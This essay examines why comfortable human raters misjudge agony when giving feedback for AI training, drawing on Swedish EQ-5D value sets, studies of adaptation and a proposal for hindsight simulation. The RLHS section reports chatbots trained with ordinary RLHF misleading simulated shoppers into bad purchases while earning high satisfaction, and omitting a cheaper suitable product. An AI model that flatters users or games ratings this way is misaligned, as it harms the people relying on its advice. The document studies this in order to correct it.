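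The peak-end rule isn't a complete account of memory. According to *From Experience to Memory*, it originated in experiments with short film clips, in which people moved a slider to show how they felt. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people's memories of a demanding mental task also reflected their average discomfort, though not the total. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites evidence that peaks and ends matter less after somewhere between three and seven weeks, when people rely more on general knowledge about the event. It also cites a study in which people's ratings of a whole ordinary day mostly followed the average over time, and the end of the day hardly mattered.

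A former patient who rates AI answers two years after their last cluster headache may therefore rely mostly on what they know about the attacks, such as how long they lasted and that they were unbearable. That could help them account for duration, but it might not help them judge how intense the pain was.

### Asking 45,000 Swedes about their own health

Own-state valuation asks people to value the health state they are in now. *Swedish experience-based value sets for EQ-5D health states* (Burström, Sun and colleagues, 2013) used postal surveys from the Scania region in 2004 and Stockholm County in 2006. People aged 18 to 80 filled in the EQ-5D, then valued their current health with a time trade-off (TTO), marking a number of years on a line from 0 to 10. About 45,000 people answered, and the researchers fitted a model to the results.

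Like other trade-offs by patients, these answers reflect decisions rather than experienced utility, and people who have been ill for decades still have to imagine full health. Brazier and colleagues add that nobody knows whether respondents imagine their health staying the same for ten years, or whether they also consider parts of their lives unrelated to health.

The Swedish surveys also asked people to rate their health from 0 to 100, which Brazier and colleagues think may come closer to how people feel at that moment. But people tend to pick round numbers on such scales. The surveys' scale ran from the worst to the best imaginable health and had no point for being dead, so its values can't be used directly in a QALY calculation.

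The TTO line had a different problem. It stopped at 0 years, so someone who thought their own life was much worse than death could only mark 0. This Swedish set therefore lacks negative values partly because of how the question worked, and their absence doesn't show that nobody in Sweden was living in a state they considered worse than death.

### How the weights change

Sweden now has value sets of both kinds for the five-level EQ-5D. *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden* (Sun, Chuang and colleagues, 2022) used 775 interviews about imagined states. Burström, Teni and colleagues (2020) used a postal survey in which people valued their own health, and reported the results in *Experience-Based Swedish TTO and VAS Value Sets for EQ-5D-5L Health States*. Karolinska Institutet's *Codes to calculate EQ-5D-5L index* lists the weights from the survey. The table applies both sets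 to a person who can walk normally but has several other problems.

| | Imagined states | Own state |
|---|---|---|
| No problems at all | 1 | 0.976 |
| Slight problems with self-care | −0.019 | −0.025 |
| Moderate problems with usual activities | −0.048 | −0.114 |
| Severe pain or discomfort | −0.319 | −0.102 |
| Extreme anxiety or depression | −0.394 | −0.234 |
| At least one problem at the worst level | none | −0.002 |
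| Value of the state | 0.220 | 0.497 |

Severe pain lowers the value of a health state about three times as much when people imagine it as when they have it. Trouble with usual activities counts more than twice as much for people who have it as for people who imagine it. At the worst levels, pain has the largest weight in the set based on imagined states. In the set based on people's own states, anxiety or depression has the largest weight, at 0.234, compared with 0.197 for extreme pain and 0.052 for being unable to walk.

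Extreme anxiety or depression gets a smaller weight when people who have it value their own state than when people value imagined states. It ranks first in own-state valuations only because the weight for pain shrinks even more. In this comparison, mental health therefore matters more only relative to other problems, and the ranking doesn't show that people with extreme anxiety or depression find it worse than outsiders expect.

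The two sets differ most for severe states. The worst state has a value of −0.31 when people imagine it and 0.24 in the own-state set. For mild states, own-state values are slightly lower, partly because even people who report no problems on the questionnaire give their health a value below 1. In the earlier study, Burström and colleagues suggest that these people may have problems the EQ-5D doesn't cover, or problems too small to report.

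Sun and colleagues warn that the methods differed too much for a direct comparison. Their interviews, for instance, allowed values below 0, and 13% of the answers were negative. The order of the weights also varies between countries. In an American study of over 74,000 people that Brazier and colleagues cite, trouble with usual activities mattered most to people rating their own health. In the first Swedish surveys, EQ-5D answers explained only about 24% of the variation in people's trade-offs, so two people with the same answers could value their health very differently.

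### People missing from the worst states

Few people in these surveys were in the worst states. In the first Swedish dataset, only 50 of 49,169 people had the worst level of mobility. Of the 243 possible states, 148 appeared, and only 80 appeared among five or more people who answered the TTO.

Having so few people in these states can produce absurd results. In the first model that Burström and colleagues fitted, some trouble with washing and dressing lowered a person's value by 0.049, while being unable to do either didn't lower it at all. They merged the two levels, so that both lower the value by 0.028. The newer own-state set has the same kind of gap, since its respondents were in 896 of the 3,125 possible states. Burström and colleagues had to merge the two worst levels for mobility, self-care and usual activities, so the set gives almost the same value to someone with severe trouble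 walking and someone who can't walk.

Larger surveys of the general population would add people in rare health states only slowly. When Brazier and colleagues pooled three online surveys with 8,600 respondents, only the six most common states had more than 200 people each, and the 200th most common had three. They suggest choosing the states that matter most for the model and looking for people in them. Patient registers are one place to look. Teni, Burström and colleagues used Swedish registers to study nine patient groups in *Experience-based health state valuation using the EQ VAS* (2023).

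Finding more patients doesn't solve the problem if those who suffer most are least likely to reply. Suppose half the people in a state value it at 0.6 and half at 0, so the true average is 0.3. If 80% of the first half reply but only 20% of the second, the survey average will be 0.48, however many people the researchers contact. Brazier and colleagues expect this bias to differ between kinds of illness, so no single correction would remove it. The Swedish respondents also did the task by post, without practice or an interviewer's help, which may have put off the sickest people.

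Researchers can't fill these gaps with experiments either. Krueger and colleagues describe studies that improve people's mood by leaving a coin for them to find, or worsen it with a sad film or an impossible task, but nobody could ethically put volunteers in agony to collect ratings. The data have to come from people who are in pain anyway, such as women in labour or patients with burns or kidney stones. This isn't possible for torture, because a researcher who could collect ratings during it would have a duty to try to stop it.

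### No common unit of pain

If one patient rates an attack 7 and another rates theirs 9, the second may be in more pain or may just use higher numbers. There is evidence that such reports contain real information. Krueger and colleagues cite a 15-year study of young Australians in which people whose reported happiness was one standard deviation above average were 1.5 times as likely to marry in the following years. But the study doesn't show that a 7 means the same thing to everyone, and it concerns ordinary happiness rather than agony.

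Each person turns a feeling x into a rating f(x), where f rises with x but may have a different shape for each person. The U-index doesn't depend on that shape, because it uses only the order of each person's own ratings, but a sum of ratings does, even for one person. Three hours of pain rated 3 add up to 9 and one hour rated 8 adds up to 8, so the three hours seem worse. But if each extra point stands for a doubling of the pain, then 8 is 32 times as bad as 3, and the single hour is more than ten times as bad as the three hours.

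The ratings alone can't show which is right. Researchers could ask the patient how many hours at 3 they would accept to avoid one hour at 8, but the answer would be a choice, probably based on memory. Economists similarly object that people give up nothing when they rate any momentary feeling, so it is unclear what a one-point difference is worth to them.

### What an AI dataset could record

A company could combine these methods to collect better feedback about agony. Suppose it recruits people with cluster headaches who agree to record when each attack begins and ends and which treatment they use. During the attack, they also rate the strength of their pain and other feelings every few minutes, if they can. They rate the same attack from memory the next day and again two months later. Both times, they also compare the same pairs of AI answers about risky treatments. Those who are willing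 also compare these pairs during an attack.

This dataset would show how close in time each rater was to the pain when they chose an answer, and whether their choices changed as the pain faded. It should also record missed ratings. If the company left them out, an attack too painful to rate would make the rater's average day look better than it was.

The company would still be unable to make some comparisons from the ratings alone, including the one it needs for advice about the back operation. That advice depends on how much worse nerve pain is than a sore back, compared with how much better relief is. If the company began collecting ratings shortly before surgery, patients whose operation worked would rate the sore back and the relief, and patients with nerve pain would rate the sore back and the nerve pain. No patient would rate all three, so the company would have to assume that the two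 groups use the numbers in the same way.

A scale from 0 to 10 also limits how bad patients can rate an outcome. Suppose patients rate their pain 3 with a sore back and 1 after a successful operation. Even if everyone with nerve pain rates it 10, the ratings make it only (10 − 3) / (3 − 1) = 3.5 times as bad as the relief is good. Exercise becomes the better choice only if nerve pain is about 500 times as bad. A model that relied on the sum of these ratings would therefore recommend the operation, even if every patient with nerve pain thought it was a thousand times as bad.

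The ratings also couldn't show how agony compares with being dead, because nobody can rate being dead from experience. For torture, the company would have no ratings made during it, only what survivors remember.

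## Giving raters experience or its results before they judge

Ratings made during agony will always be scarce, so companies will still depend mostly on raters who are comfortable. They could inform these raters better, expose them to mild pain, or show them what happens after someone takes the advice they are rating. They could also recruit people who have lived through agony, or correct the ratings with a formula. Health economists have tested giving information to people who are asked to value disability and illness. The AI experiments concern ordinary consumer advice and a simple driving game, so none shows how these remedies would affect ratings of agony.

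### Making people think about adaptation

Healthy people tend to overlook adaptation, so researchers have tried reminding them of it. Peter Ubel and colleagues asked people to remember an upsetting event and consider how their feelings about it had changed. According to *The impact of disease adaptation information on general population values* (McTaggart Cowan, Tsuchiya and O'Cathain, 2010), this raised people's ratings of life with paraplegia.

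In *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation* (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel, 2005), 359 people compared saving the lives of people with paraplegia with saving healthy people. The half who did a similar exercise first valued saving people with paraplegia more highly than the others did. They also valued saving people who already had paraplegia almost the same as saving people who were about to develop it, which suggests they were no longer focusing on the shock of becoming paralysed.

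The exercise had no significant effect when the researchers instead asked how much people would give up to avoid a condition. In *Considering Adaptation in Preference Elicitations* (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2005), 1,117 Americans valued paraplegia, amputation below the knee, a colostomy and severe pain, using either the time trade-off (TTO) or the standard gamble. The researchers speculate that thinking about adaptation changes what people expect a condition to feel like, but not how much they would give up to avoid it. If so, the exercise may do little for AI training, because a rater could learn that life with a colostomy is better than they thought and still prefer the same answer about surgery.

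Recordings of real patients had more effect. McTaggart Cowan and colleagues interviewed 200 people in two South Yorkshire towns. Half of them valued three states of rheumatoid arthritis in a 25-year TTO, without knowing the name of the disease. They then listened to three patients describing how they lived with arthritis, discussed each recording with the interviewer, and valued the states again. The table compares their average answers with patients' values from an earlier study.

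| State | Before the recordings | After the recordings | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Moderate | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Severe | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The recordings raised the value people gave the severe state by the equivalent of about four years in 25, which closed roughly two-fifths of the gap with patients. But people already agreed with patients about the mild state, and the recordings made them rate it higher than patients did. The recordings may therefore raise values in general, whether or not they were too low.

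The effect may also be smaller than the table suggests, because people who have already given one number may feel that the interviewer expects a higher one after an encouraging story. The other half of the participants heard the recordings before valuing anything, and gave the severe state an average of 0.36. That is only 0.11 higher than the first answers of people who hadn't heard them, a difference chance could easily produce given how much the answers varied. The researchers then showed this group the patients' values, including 0.66 for the severe state, but the group's average for that state rose only to 0.42.

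The recordings were also a poor match for the severe state. That state included extreme pain and being unable to climb five steps, but one of the recorded patients swam a mile most mornings. McTaggart Cowan and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and add that the recordings may have been too positive because they came from a website meant to support patients.

A shift toward patients' values is also weak evidence that raters have become more accurate. Brazier and colleagues describe a review of 14 studies that tried to inform the public, and note that it is hard to tell whether people were better informed except by checking whether their values were closer to patients'. By that test, a rater who copied the patients' numbers would count as perfectly informed. A better test would be whether the exercise improves predictions that researchers can check, such as healthy people's predictions of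 mood on dialysis.

Asking raters to think about the rest of a person's life could make their ratings of agony worse. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) report that football fans made more moderate predictions about how a win or loss would affect their happiness after thinking about everything else that would demand their attention. The same exercise is useful for imagining life in a wheelchair, which still contains friends and work. But severe pain drives out other thoughts, so a rater who pictured a torture victim's friends and work would probably underestimate the suffering even more.

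### Teaching raters how to judge

AI researchers have also tried to change how raters make comparisons. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had people compare short drives in a simple game where a car lost a point for each move and gained points for collecting coins and reaching its destination. People could judge a drive by the points it earned or by how close its moves came to the best available ones. Training people to use one of these rules, or showing them the relevant score for each drive, made their choices follow that rule closely. But on a new task, trained people's choices didn't follow one of the two rules at all, perhaps because the work was too tiring.

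A company could similarly teach raters to multiply the badness of an outcome by its probability. That would help raters who ignore a risk because it is small, but it wouldn't teach them how bad the outcome is. If the company displayed "nerve pain: −100" on the screen, the ratings would mostly reflect the company's own number.

### A small dose of pain

Two of the 14 studies in the review tried to reproduce a condition's symptoms. A company could do something similar by having raters hold a hand in ice water before they judge answers about pain. The earlier experiments suggest that this would help with decisions about ice water, but it could distort a choice between mild and severe pain.

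In the earlier projection-bias example, a comfortable person valued severe pain at −60 instead of −100, and someone already in mild pain valued it at −64. The comfortable person would also value mild pain at −6 instead of −10, and so would correctly judge severe pain to be ten times as bad. The person in mild pain would value mild pain correctly at −10, and so would judge severe pain to be only 6.4 times as bad. Giving a rater a dose of mild pain therefore makes both values more accurate but the comparison between them less accurate. The advice about the back operation depends on comparing a sore back with nerve pain, so a rater in mild pain would be more likely to recommend surgery.

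A short, safe pain also differs from agony in ways that raters may forget. They know it will end soon and can take their hand out at any time. Someone who copes well with 30 seconds of cold might even conclude that pain is easier to bear than people claim.

Asking raters to remember their own pain would avoid hurting anyone physically. In *Activating the Annotator*, prompted recall raised annotators' harm ratings, but the study couldn't show that the higher ratings were more accurate.

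### How much weight experienced raters need

Recruiting people who have been in agony helps only if they have enough influence on the training data. If they supply 5% of the ratings, each of their ratings needs 19 times the normal weight to match the combined weight of the other 95%.

The table applies different weights to the earlier choice between option A, with a 1% risk of agony, and option B, with a certain but mild harm. As before, the experienced 5% of raters value the agony correctly at −100, the others put it at −40, and B is the better choice. The last column gives the number of equally weighted ratings that would be as precise as 10,000 weighted ones, calculated with a standard formula from survey statistics.

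| Weight of each experienced rating | Experienced raters' share of the total | Recommendations of B after training | Equivalent number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 33% | 10,000 |
| 4 | 17% | 51% | 7,600 |
| 19 | 50% | 88% | 1,900 |
| Only experienced raters count | 100% | 99% | 500 |

A weight of about 4 is enough to make the two options equal. Higher weights improve the advice but make it depend on fewer people. If ten people supplied all the experienced ratings, a weight of 19 would give each of them 5% of the total influence. One person who disliked surgery for unrelated reasons could then noticeably change the model's advice.

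The calculation assumes that experienced raters are right and that the company can find them. People in severe states are so rare that the company would have to recruit through clinics or patient groups. Former patients would be easier to find than current ones, but their memories may have faded.

The extra weight should also apply only to states like those the rater has experienced. Having had cluster headaches is a good reason to give a rater's answers about severe pain more weight, but not their answers about blindness.

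### What the work asks of experienced raters

People who rate answers about their own torture or illness have to think about it repeatedly. Some patients are too ill to complete even a health survey, or are unwilling to, and rating answers for AI training could take far more work. If ten torture survivors supplied the 10,000 comparisons that Pukdee and colleagues used for each reward model, each survivor would judge 1,000 pairs of answers.

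Distress from the work could also make the ratings less reliable. If Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are right that distressing work shifts raters' preferences, survivors' later answers might partly reflect the strain of the job. Paying per comparison would make this worse, because raters would lose money by stopping when they needed to.

Excluding survivors for their own protection would leave the judgement to people who know less, and some survivors may badly want to contribute. A company could let them choose their topics, stop without losing pay, and work only on the few comparisons where experience matters most. It could also use accounts that people have already chosen to publish. McTaggart Cowan and colleagues took their arthritis recordings from such accounts, so no patient had to tell their story again for the study. Comfortable raters who rely on these accounts would still have to imagine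 the pain.

### Showing raters what happens next

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ordinary RLHF rewards a chatbot for raising false hopes, because raters judge its advice before they know how things turn out. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), is meant to give raters the benefit of hindsight by simulating the consequences, so that no one is exposed to them.

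In their main test, a chatbot advises a simulated shopper who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the shopper can't. After the conversation, the shopper decides what to buy, if anything. A language model acting as a "world model" then simulates the result, for example by revealing that the television lacks 8K. An evaluator, also a language model in these tests, considers the conversation and the result and chooses between this shop's service and another's. The researchers then train the chatbot on these choices in the usual way.

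The world model predicts the result without seeing what the chatbot said about the products, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated result by describing a bad television as a good one. The chatbot therefore has no reason to mislead anyone, even if the world model makes mistakes.

Liang and colleagues scored each decision by how well it served the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,860 when $1,438 would have been enough scored 0.77. After ordinary training, a chatbot built on Llama-2-7B earned a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its shoppers scored −0.71 on average. With RLHS, satisfaction was 0.41, but the shoppers' score rose to 0.18. Their score was still 0.12 when the chatbot's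 own, much smaller model simulated the results. In tests on restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, ordinary training also raised satisfaction while making decisions worse.

The researchers also had 200 people shop with help from one of two trained chatbots. Buyers rated the service before and after learning whether the product met their requirements, then chose whether to keep it.

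| | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

This is strong evidence that hindsight reduces one kind of misleading advice. It is weaker evidence about human feedback, because both chatbots had learned from an AI evaluator's choices. In a separate check, that evaluator agreed with the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested. But with only ten scenarios, a perfect result would happen about 6% of the time even if the true rate of agreement were 75%.

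Liang and colleagues also report a case in which the chatbot trained with hindsight failed a shopper who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. It recommended one for $950 without mentioning a suitable one for $770. The evaluator had learned only about the product the shopper bought. A medical version could have the same problem if raters saw how an operation turned out but not what would have happened if the patient had tried exercise instead.

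Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) also criticises training on immediate ratings, but focuses on harms that build up over many conversations, such as losing skills or close relationships. Simulating the result of a single purchase wouldn't reveal these harms.

A simulation must also be long to show the full harm of lasting pain. Liang and colleagues prove that after N steps, the part of the outcome the evaluator hasn't seen can account for at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two options, where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If a step is a month and γ is 0.99, this limit is 88% after a year and 30% after ten years. Someone who saw only the first year after a back operation could miss most of the harm from lifelong nerve pain.

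### Why hindsight doesn't supply the feeling

A shopper can learn whether a television has 8K resolution by reading a sentence, but a rater who reads "the patient is now in agony" learns that the pain has happened while remaining comfortable. In the projection-bias formula, the simulation removes doubt about the outcome but doesn't change the rater's own state or the value of a, so a rater with a = 0.6 will still value the agony at −40 instead of −100. A more vivid simulation might change the rating, but nobody would know whether the new rating was correct.

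Hindsight can even make advice about rare outcomes worse. Suppose raters value agony correctly and see one simulated result for each option before choosing. In 99 cases out of 100, option A goes well and looks better than B by 0.5, so they choose A about 62% of the time. In the remaining case, A leads to agony and they almost certainly choose B. Overall they choose B only 38% of the time, and a model trained on their choices with λ = 0.1 would recommend B less than 1% of the time. When the same raters judged the 1% risk in advance, the model recommended B 99% of the time.

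This happens because each comparison counts once, however terrible the result was. It wouldn't happen if raters scored each result and the company averaged the scores, which is closer to what Liang and colleagues' theory describes. Raters could also see all the possible results together with their probabilities. But both solutions require raters to know how bad the agony is, which they can't learn from the simulation. The problem wouldn't have shown up in the shopping tests, because a product either had the required feature or didn't.

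### Correcting the ratings afterwards

A developer could instead correct raters' answers with a formula. This requires nothing more from people who have suffered, but it works only if the developer knows the direction and size of the error. Adding the same amount to every answer can fail when the error varies with severity, as it did in the arthritis study. If we take patients' values as correct, the public's values before hearing the recordings were right for the mild state but too low by 0.09 for the moderate state and 0.41 for the severe state. Adding the average error of 0.17 to all three would raise the mild state to 0.98, almost full health, and the severe state to only 0.42, far below the patients' 0.66.

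*A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* argues that a suitable measurement model could largely remove the effects of adaptation from health values. Such a model might correct for differences in how patients use a scale. But some adaptation makes people's lives better, and removing that effect would make the values less accurate measures of how they feel.

The back operation would need two corrections in opposite directions. Suppose a comfortable rater thinks lifelong nerve pain is 300 times as bad as the relief is good. If a = 0.6, correcting for the rater's failure to imagine the pain raises the figure to 750, above the 500 at which exercise becomes the better choice. But the rater may also have ignored adaptation. If adaptation makes up for 50% of the loss, as Oswald and Powdthavee estimated for moderate disability, the figure falls to 375 and the operation is better. If it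 makes up for 30%, their estimate for severe disability, the figure is 525 and exercise is better. Neither estimate comes from people with nerve pain. A developer could train the model to make a firm recommendation only when all plausible corrections favour the same option. Otherwise, the model could help the patient make an informed choice, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest.
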